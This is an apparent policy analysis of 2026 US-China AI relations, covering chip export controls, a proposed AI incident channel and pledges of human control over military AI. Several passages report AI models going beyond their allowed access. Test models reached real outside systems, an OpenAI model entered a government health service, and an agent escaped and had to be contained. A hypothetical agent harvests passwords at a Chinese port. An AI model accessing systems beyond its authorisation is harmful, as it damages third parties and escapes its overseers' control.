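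Chinese buyers have also shown little interest in the chips they are allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had expected its January rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but he had seen "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, AsiaOne reports. He gave no sales figures, and the administration has a reason to report weak demand because critics accuse it of arming a rival.

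His account is plausible, but it does not mean that Chinese companies have lost interest in American chips. Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was looking for access to Nvidia chips in European data centres in early November. It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, through a data centre in Indonesia. The H200 is second-tier by comparison. Moonshot wanted the best chips available, even though the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to stop needing American chips.

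Because of this difference, an American offer of more H200s would get very little from China in a chips-for-safety bargain. To get a serious safety commitment, the United States would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or remote access to them, but in November it moved firmly away from doing so.

### What the November rule requires

Before November, the American controls had a gap. The Commerce Department would by default refuse to license advanced chips for a Chinese company's operations abroad, but a foreign cloud provider could buy the chips and rent them to the same company. Hess notes that American law did not restrict such rentals.

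On 16 November the department filed a rule to close the gap, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in a client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

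"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a group of chips can do. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so the new threshold equals about 570 chips at that limit. This is enough for a lot of research but far less than a company needs to train a frontier model. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. It also applies to operators that already have the chips and later start using them for Chinese customers.

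Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a risk that buyers will divert them to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt in those five countries if the supplier reports the transaction. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January, so parts of it may change.

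The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Commerce Department's export control agency, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore both leads the AI talks with China and wrote the chip rule. It could have waited until after Shenzhen or offered to soften the rule in return for a safety promise, but there is no public sign that it did either. So the talks did not lead the United States to hold back on chips.

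The timing seems to have had more to do with Washington than with China. Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to it. Morrison Foerster adds that people expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's chip policy. Bessent had also spoken publicly of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. That disagreement may explain why a Commerce Department press release credits another department with writing the rule.

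A spying scandal at one American company led to new controls within weeks, which is awkward for supporters of a bargain. If China had accepted safety commitments in October in exchange for remote access, it would have lost that access in November for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What it costs Chinese laboratories

Moonshot cancelled its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with its plans as saying that this could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

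Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late before the rule took effect, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the American government and American companies.

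These estimates come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is for a complete loss of access, which has not happened yet. Chinese companies will also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the internal values a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. The rule will probably slow Chinese laboratories by some months but not stop them.

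A delay of that length is still worth bargaining over. It could also make China more willing to talk, if Bessent is right that the American lead makes Chinese officials willing to negotiate. But they may conclude that the United States wants their companies to fail and is using talk of shared risk as a cover. The Chinese government's statements so far don't show which effect is stronger.

### Beijing's response

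Two Chinese ministries objected to the rule on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to common understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised "necessary measures" without naming any. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson went a little further, saying the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted. But the spokesperson also asked the United States to return to consultation.

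Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue or the incident channel in these statements. The commerce ministry's silence is more significant, because it had announced both as results of its own negotiations seven weeks earlier and could easily have threatened them. Two days later Xi met Trump as planned.

China had reacted similarly before. On 4 June, about two weeks after confirming the agreement to hold AI talks, it protested against an earlier American move to close chip "loopholes" and told the United States to correct its "wrong practices", as Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports. The first AI session went ahead in September.

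Chinese state media connect the two subjects. In an editorial on 12 November, before the rule appeared, China Daily said the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, and called this a contradiction between its words and actions. It also supported more dialogue. So far China has raised chips as a grievance alongside the talks but has not made them a condition of attending.

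### Limits on the models themselves

Both governments have also considered restricting the use of AI models across borders. According to Quartz, in July the United States was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their most capable ones. Neither government appears to have adopted a general limit, though Global Times carried a Chinese protest in October against an American ban on government agencies' use of DeepSeek's models.

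On 17 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it could rival the best American models at some tasks. Chinese open-weight models were gaining users abroad, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) describes how people in Silicon Valley argued after the release over whether to ban them.

On 21 July, the day news broke that he would lead the AI talks, Bessent wrote on X that he was considering imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of gaining access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. By late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about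 hosting K3 on their cloud services, and wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

The September session took place despite these threats, which again suggests that the dialogue can survive a fight over technology. But the proposals also show why safety and trade are hard to separate in substance. If China stopped its companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, it would keep the models away from foreign criminals, which is Bessent's stated aim for the talks, but also from foreign competitors. An American ban on Chinese models could likewise protect users from insecure software, protect American companies from cheap rivals, or do both. Officials could honestly put either measure on a safety agenda or a trade agenda.

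The United States has meanwhile loosened its policy on exporting model weights. The November rule formally removed a Biden-era export control category for the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. American officials are restricting the chips used to train models while giving up a legal tool for restricting the models themselves, although their worries about criminals and terrorists have more to do with the models.

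### What a condition would look like

China would be most clearly linking AI safety talks to chip controls if its officials postponed an AI session, or refused to staff the incident channel, and cited the controls as the reason. The closest recorded case is the missing November session. China may have withheld it in protest at the remote-access rule, but no Chinese official has said so, and the session had not taken place before the rule appeared either. Bessent would have had reason to complain about a boycott, but he presented the trip to Shenzhen as a success for AI diplomacy. China may still have refused privately.

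On the American side, a chip licence that depended on safety tests would be a sign that chips were being traded for safety. So would relief from the remote-access rule soon after a Chinese promise about frontier models. But the United States may well soften the rule for other reasons. Data centre operators can lobby against it until 19 January, and China will probably raise it in negotiations over the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January. Relief would count as trading chips for safety only if China gave a commitment on AI in return. If it came with a Chinese purchase of coal or farm goods instead, it would be an ordinary trade deal.

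## Whether an AI incident channel would work

The incident channel has less to do with chips than anything else the two presidents agreed on AI in September. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left export controls aside, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The channel also requires little of American companies, and even the R Street Institute, which opposes binding limits, favours crisis lines. Most of the doubts about the channel are practical.

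### What the two governments have said

In their official texts, the two governments each promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents in one sentence, without further detail, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

According to Phoenix Television, Bessent had told CNBC by 21 September that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents. Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, adds that he wanted to start discussing protocols so that both sides would share an understanding of the main risks. He mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors.

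It is harder to tell how far the work has got. On the day of those reports, Stanciuc wrote that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Five days later, both governments announced an agreement. But on 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. In mid-November the two countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen does not mention the channel. The governments have probably agreed that a channel should exist without settling how to use it. There is no public sign that anyone has sent a message through it.

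Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, how quickly a warning must go out, or what either side should do after receiving one. Staffing alone could take some negotiation. In China, AI formally belongs to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Washington has no equivalent and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The Treasury, which proposed the channel, is another candidate, but it would be an unusual choice because the work requires a duty officer at all hours.

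The governments have not said whether their armed forces would be involved in the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. If an AI system entered a military network by accident, the incident could fall under both arrangements or neither.

### What earlier lines achieved

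Governments have built crisis hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ordinary diplomatic messages proved dangerously slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his telegrams to a messenger and, as he later recalled, could only pray that he would go straight to the Western Union office. Ruhl (2024) tells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to argue that Washington and Beijing should set up a line for AI incidents before they have a similar scare.

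| Year | Arrangement | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Washington–Moscow hotline | Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1971 | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents | Provided for messages about accidents over the hotline, and for warnings of planned missile launches |
| 1972 | US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | American and Chinese experts still cite it as a model |
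| 1987 | US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | American and Russian centres still provide a round-the-clock link for arms control notices |
| 1998 | Beijing–Washington hotline | Little public record |
| 2008 | US–China defence telephone link | Reportedly used to reassure China in 2020; Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 |

Ruhl warns that hotlines are hard to evaluate, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without one. The 1972 agreement has a good reputation in both countries. An American commission on AI and national security proposed a version of it for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, has cited its success as an example for managing the rivalry. This reputation is weaker evidence than a count of avoided collisions would be, but it makes the idea easier to propose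 in Beijing.

The two American attempts to use the defence link give a better idea of what could go wrong. In 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials would not take American calls. Milley was offering reassurance, whereas the Chinese officials would have had to explain their own country's embarrassing incident. An AI accident at a Chinese laboratory would be much more like the balloon incident.

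Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to the Chinese system, in which junior officers have no authority to improvise and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response. That "may take days if not longer", she writes in an article that Baptista and Chen quote.

A notification centre avoids some of this difficulty, because a written notice can arrive without anyone agreeing to a conversation, while a hotline call fails if the other side does not pick up. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the 1987 centres, which send short messages in a fixed format. Bessent has spoken of both a "hotline" and a "notification process" without saying which he means. A notification process seems the better choice for AI accidents, at least for warnings from Washington to Beijing. A Chinese duty officer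 would still need permission to send a notice to Washington.

### A test that reaches the wrong network

Companies' disclosures in 2026 suggest that a first message through the channel might be about an AI model entering a real outside system during a test. Between late July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had done this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, while a configuration error had connected them to the internet. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an exercise in June, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records.

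Suppose the same thing happens across the Pacific. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, an American lab has an AI agent practise breaking into a copy of a company's network, but someone has left a route to the internet open. The agent reaches the real scheduling system of a Chinese port, where it is already Saturday morning, and starts collecting passwords.

Governments can use the channel only after someone notices an incident. The port's engineers may see strange logins within the hour, or not at all. The laboratory may find out only when an employee reads the agent's records the next day. The American government is likely to know least, because its oversight of AI companies is light and largely voluntary. Al-Sayed notes that some of the year's breaches became known only because companies reported them. If the laboratory misses the intrusion or doesn't report it, the American official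 responsible for the channel has nothing to send.

Then someone has to work out whose agent it was and whether anyone ordered the intrusion. To the port, it looks like traffic from rented servers in the United States, which could as easily come from a criminal or an intelligence agency. The laboratory can settle the matter in minutes by comparing its records with the times of the logins. This difference in knowledge is the best reason for having a channel, because the people who know the intrusion was an accident are in a different country from the people who need to know.

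The Cold War arrangements were simpler in this respect. As Al-Sayed notes, they carried notices about actions for which the governments were responsible, so the sender already had the facts. The facts about an AI incident start out with a private company, or possibly with no company at all if the model is open-weight. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese developer has no record of the attack and the Chinese government has nothing to report. The channel would therefore work much better for laboratory accidents than for attacks by non-state actors, which were Bessent's original concern.

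In the port example, the laboratory has to tell its government, which then has to tell China. The company's lawyers will want to know what it is admitting to, and the intelligence agencies may ask for time to check that the message would not expose one of their operations. This could conceivably take an hour if officials have agreed on a procedure beforehand, but it could easily take the whole weekend if they have not. If the laboratory were Chinese and the port American, Freeman's account suggests that the message would take several days.

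Sending the message is the easy part. The message could give the time of the intrusion, the servers' addresses, the systems the agent touched, whether the agent has stopped, and the name of an engineer to call. The two governments would need a secure line, an agreed form in both languages, and people on duty at weekends.

The Chinese official who receives the notice must then decide whether to believe it. When American and Chinese experts acted out a similar crisis in their unofficial talks, they quickly saw that nobody would accept a faulty algorithm as an excuse. A written notice has an advantage over an excuse because the port can compare it with its own logs and see whether the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it had. The notice will be more convincing if it arrives before China complains, and most convincing if it mentions a compromised machine that the port had not found.

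A record of earlier, routine messages would help too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose routine exchanges about incidents and domestic rules, modelled on the two countries' regular consultations on safety at sea. They think such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

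If China believes the notice, the port can disconnect the affected machines and change its passwords, and the government can refrain from retaliating while it checks the details. The laboratory should keep the agent switched off and preserve its records. Engineers may well do more good than diplomats at this stage, as they reportedly did when a Z.ai model helped contain the escaped OpenAI agent. Godek and Elmgren also propose a joint review afterwards.

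Speed is the main threat to this fairly good outcome. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals Baptista and Chen describe, worries that one country's automated defences could respond to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the response for an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. If that exchange took six minutes, a notice that took six hours to approve would arrive too late. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, but faster communication would not help much either. Requiring human approval before a system strikes back would give officials more time to use the channel.

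A misunderstanding about an incident at a port might lead to financial losses and a round of sanctions, but one involving networks that also serve nuclear forces could be far more serious. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 statement of American nuclear policy suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. An accident on that scale is improbable, but it is when a government would most want an early explanation from the other side.

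### What counts as an incident

In a variation of the example, the agent copies a list of passwords, the laboratory notices within the hour and shuts the agent down, and no ship is late. This case raises the question of whether the United States would have to tell China.

An American official who takes "serious" to mean serious damage will decide not to report the intrusion. If engineers at the port find traces of it three weeks later, the Chinese government, which regards any entry into a port as serious, will conclude that the Americans knew and hid it. Before the channel existed, China could have inferred very little from American silence, but now it would see that silence as a decision not to report. A channel without an agreed threshold could therefore leave the two governments more suspicious than they were without one.

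In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries have not agreed which events call for a warning or how each should react to one, so either could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

The year's cases show that which incidents get reported would depend heavily on how the rule is worded. An accident like OpenAI's in Australia would count if the rule covered unauthorised entry into the other country's systems, but probably not if it covered only harm to people or property. In an interview with the news site Axios, which Brown wrote up, Bessent said that Kimi, the Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He believes the episode helped persuade Chinese officials that the technology was powerful. A government might reasonably want a warning about a leak like that, but most definitions built around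 hacking would not cover it, because nobody broke into anything.

The European Union has trouble with the same question inside a single legal system. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds the law vague about how to decide when an incident is serious, and questions whether everyone will interpret it the same way. European companies can expect regulators and courts to settle the meaning eventually, but the United States and China would have to negotiate it, which is presumably why Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first on their list of tasks.

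Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings, and even a harmless intrusion can cause one. The threshold for reporting an incident would therefore work better if it depended on whether the other government could plausibly mistake the incident for a deliberate attack, rather than on the damage done. The port case would meet this threshold even if no ship were delayed. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would not. Officials could add a short list of places where any entry is reportable, starting with the energy, finance and healthcare systems that Jiang proposed protecting.

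Ruhl would also have the governments notify each other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement covered planned missile launches. This would give earlier warning, but each country would also learn what its rival was about to build. Covering only accidents is probably ambitious enough for a first version.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Intelligence agencies are most likely to object that reporting incidents would reveal secrets. A country that reports an intrusion into its own networks reveals what it can detect there, and one that reports a mistake by its own AI agent gives the rival a list of addresses to study. A fixed form limits this, because officials can decide in advance what to leave out, but it doesn't help when an accident overlaps with a real spying operation. Governments will stay silent in those cases, so the channel will have to keep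 working even when some incidents go unreported.

Embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent, as the balloon affair suggests. American companies have admitted such failures in public and carried on, and a confidential notice ought to be easier than a public one. Chinese officials have less reason to be reassured by this, because they would be admitting a failure to a rival government that might publicize it, and would probably have to explain it to their own superiors first. An agreement to keep notices confidential for a fixed period would help, as long as the first few did not leak.

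False alarms are a more manageable problem. If laboratories report every odd login, the people on duty will soon stop reading carefully, and a mistaken warning about a power grid could cause a panic. But a government need not be certain before it sends a warning. Jiang suggests that it could describe an event as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category lets it send an early message and correct it later. Low-grade notices need not go to a minister immediately.

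Critics could also object that an alert reveals what a model can do. If an American agent gets into a well-defended Chinese port, China learns that American agents can do this, and its engineers will want to know how. The sender can report which machines the agent reached without describing its method, but the port's operators cannot fix the weakness unless someone tells them what it was, so the sender would have to choose between protecting the method and helping the port. Alerts about accidents that companies disclose publicly anyway would reveal less, and Chan's suggestion of beginning with partly public information suits them well.

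A suspicious government that receives a notice will also wonder whether the accident was real. A government caught spying could use the channel to claim officially that a laboratory's AI agent had entered the network by accident. This claim would be easy to make once, but harder to sustain if the government had to name the laboratory and the test and stop the activity at once, because an agency cannot stop the activity and keep its access. Repeated "accidents" in valuable networks would soon make the excuse worthless.

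Al-Sayed raises the most fundamental objection, which is that the channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable, because otherwise officials will only pass on what the companies choose to tell them. "Pointless" is too strong, since companies disclosed a lot voluntarily in 2026. But a company that disclosed one accident may not disclose the next, especially if it learns that its report will go to Beijing. Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility, and that government reviews of their models are voluntary for now. A law requiring companies to report break-ins to the American government within, say, a day would improve the channel more than better equipment would, and Congress could pass it without China's agreement.

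## Whether the promise of human control over military AI means anything

The incident channel is for AI systems that act without orders, but the two governments have also discussed how much their armed forces should order AI systems to do. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. The Shenzhen promise would affect much more of what armed forces do, but there is far less evidence for it.

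### The wording in Lima and Shenzhen

In the White House's account of Lima, the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI. The next sentence, on military AI, is much vaguer: the two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

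China published two accounts of the Lima meeting. Its formal readout, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes the nuclear promise but not military AI. A longer summary, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. China therefore publicly affirmed everything the White House reported on the subject, though it gave the nuclear promise more prominence.

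China may have needed some persuading. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that the United States had been pressing a reluctant China to agree, and notes that the nuclear promise came at the very end of the main part of China's readout. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, which came from an international meeting in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain what had changed, and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and now they did, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

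The main evidence on Shenzhen is Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November. AsiaOne reports that he described the understanding in three different ways during the interview.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's words |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "any military decisions that SI makes"; "major military actions"; the launch of a "major military operation" |
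| What humans do | Keep "control" | Are "involved" |
| What AI may not do | Not stated | Be "autonomous" in major military actions |
| Chinese confirmation | In two official accounts | None in the official readout |

Bessent's versions of the promise would allow different things. If humans must take part in any military decision an AI system makes, the promise covers even a single drone choosing a truck to hit. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an attack and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it. Bessent was speaking on television and probably did not weigh each phrase, but nobody has published a more careful version that would show which promise Xi accepted.

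### The search for a Chinese confirmation

Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting is fuller than the English one, but it adds nothing on military AI. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control comes at the end of a paragraph on Taiwan, trade, drugs and fraud. The readout also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, again with no mention of weapons. The word *anquan*, which describes the risks Xi wanted to prevent, can mean safety or security. Xinhua's first English report used "safety risks" and a later version used "security risks", so neither translation is good evidence that Xi was referring to armed forces.

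Xi had also told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control, in a passage about laws, monitoring and emergency response that China Central Television published. He used the phrase again at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) indicates. Xi had been repeating the phrase for months, so it cannot show that he agreed to something new in November.

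At a press conference on 26 November, a week after the summit, a reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. Chen Xi, the defence ministry's spokesman, replied that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China would help carry out what the presidents had agreed. Neither the question nor the answer mentions AI in the Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), so the omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's account.

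Bessent's phrasing suggests that a written text exists, though he may have been speaking loosely. He told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with it "when it says that both sides agree" on human involvement. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen to discuss world peace and strategic stability, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). They issued a declaration, which a Turkish reporter described as comprehensive, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026). A declaration on strategic stability would be a natural place for a sentence about human control of weapons, and if Bessent was referring to that text, the promise has a firmer basis than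 his interview. However, he did not say he meant the declaration, and he attributed the understanding to Trump and Xi alone.

Either way, neither side had explained how the promise would work, according to the 28 November headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Three kinds of human control

Suppose a navy sends forty armed drones to attack landing ships in a strait. Under the strictest form of control, an operator looks at the picture from each drone and approves each strike. If all forty find a target within the same ten minutes, a single operator has fifteen seconds for each. He will approve most of what the software suggests because he has no time to do anything else. The navy could employ more operators, but it would also need radio links the enemy could not jam.

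A looser form of control is supervision, in which the drones attack unless the operator stops them. A distracted or overloaded operator therefore allows an attack by doing nothing. Supervision is faster and works well when mistakes are rare and easy to see, but it still depends on the radio link.

In the loosest form of human control, a commander chooses the area, the type of ship and the hours of the attack, and the drones select and attack the individual ships. The commander makes a real decision, much as a captain does when he fires a homing torpedo, but he makes it in advance and may be unable to call the drones back if a hospital ship sails into the strait.

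A person is involved in all three cases. Bessent's broadest wording might rule out the one with the least human control, but his narrowest would permit all three, since a person launched the operation. War would also push both militaries towards looser control, because jamming cuts the link needed for human approval and a side that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.

The word "major" is also a problem, because a crisis between the two countries would probably start with something small, such as a drone boat firing on a patrol vessel that came too close. Few officers would call that a major military action beforehand, so the promise as Bessent described it might not apply when a human decision is most needed.

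### AI in early warning and command

A leader who hears that missiles are coming has only minutes to decide whether to order a nuclear strike, and everything he knows about the attack comes from sensors, software and the officers who interpret their output. Human control over nuclear weapons is therefore less simple than it looks, even though a leader has to give the order.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could doubt the alarm because he knew the system was new and could see how little it had detected. An officer would have much less to question if an AI system combined satellite, radar and intelligence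 data into a single estimate, say a 96 per cent chance of attack. If the officer passed that figure on, the leader would still formally make the decision, so the Lima promise would be kept.

Software can influence both the warning a commander receives and the choice of response. If it drafts three possible responses, with estimated casualties for each, a commander in a hurry will probably choose one of them without asking about others. The danger is greater where leaders plan to fire before enemy missiles land, because they have less time to check. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards this kind of plan, and the United States has long kept the option to launch this way.

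Better software could also make false alarms rarer. A system that recognised reflected sunlight would have spared Petrov his decision, and one that confirmed an attack sooner would give a leader more time to think. So a ban on AI in early warning would not obviously make anyone safer. Officers would do better to insist on seeing the raw evidence and on having at least one source of warning that does not pass through the same software.

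A recent American case suggests how human control can go wrong below the nuclear level. China Central Television, retelling a CNN report of 19 September, describes an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said the ship was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

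A human caught the mistake, which supporters of human control can cite in their favor, but humans had also written the report, accepted it and prepared the boarding. If the officer had not taken a second look, armed sailors would have boarded the ship because of a machine's error, and no version of Bessent's promise would have forbidden it. Chinese state television has an interest in publicizing American blunders, but the account came from an American network.

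### What the armed forces' own rules allow

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Most weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defences are exempt, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so any of the three forms of control might qualify.

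The Biden administration had already promised more on its own than it persuaded China to accept in the Lima statement. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends this commitment beyond the order itself to the warning and advice that reach the president.

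Both documents predate the current defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, so they are a less certain guide to 2026. China Central Television reports that early in the year he signed a strategy calling for an "AI-first" force and for faster use of AI in training, intelligence and operations. He said it would remove bureaucratic barriers. The main safeguard in the 2023 directive is a review by senior officials, which someone trying to move quickly could easily regard as such a barrier.

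China's clearest public statements are papers for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but it is hard to know how far they bind its own forces. In a 2022 paper, China called some of these weapons unacceptable. It defined them as weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what their makers expected. This definition is so narrow that few armed forces would want a weapon that meets it. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they were "always under human control", which meant, in part, that people could suspend them at any time.

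Xi used almost the same phrase in Shenzhen, though he was speaking of AI in general and may not have had the paper in mind. If Chinese officers understand his words in the paper's sense, a drone that picks its own targets is under human control as long as someone can switch it off. Bessent told American viewers that AI should not be autonomous in major actions. He and Xi could each have left the room believing that the other agreed with him.

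### Whether a vague promise helps

Sullivan made the best case for a general promise when he announced the first one. He described the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He did not claim that anyone was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. He wanted to start with a principle that neither side could easily reject and build on it.

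Such a promise can also be useful inside a government. An officer who thinks a proposed warning system gives people too little time to check its warnings can quote the president's commitment, which is harder to dismiss than a personal worry. Diplomats can ask the other side how it keeps the promise, and a refusal to answer is informative. The Lima statement has at least outlasted the administration that negotiated it, although Sullivan admitted he had no assurance from Trump's team. China Central Television recounted both halves of the statement in October 2026 as part of the history of the AI dialogue.

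Sceptics can also cite Sullivan, because if neither country was going to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, a promise not to do so changed no plans. With drones, outsiders cannot see whether one waits for human approval, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight. McGuire doubts that either country would give up the advantages of AI outside nuclear weapons, as the Shenzhen understanding would require.

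The sceptics are mostly right about Shenzhen. Bessent said the race for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, but a limit on autonomous weapons that both armed forces took seriously would affect the race a good deal, because each side would have to give up speed in a war over Taiwan and hope that the other did the same. Bessent saw no conflict, which suggests that he did not expect the Pentagon to give up much. The sceptics are less persuasive about Lima. Both countries want to keep that promise, so they give up little by making it, and even a small chance of preventing a mistake makes it worth having.

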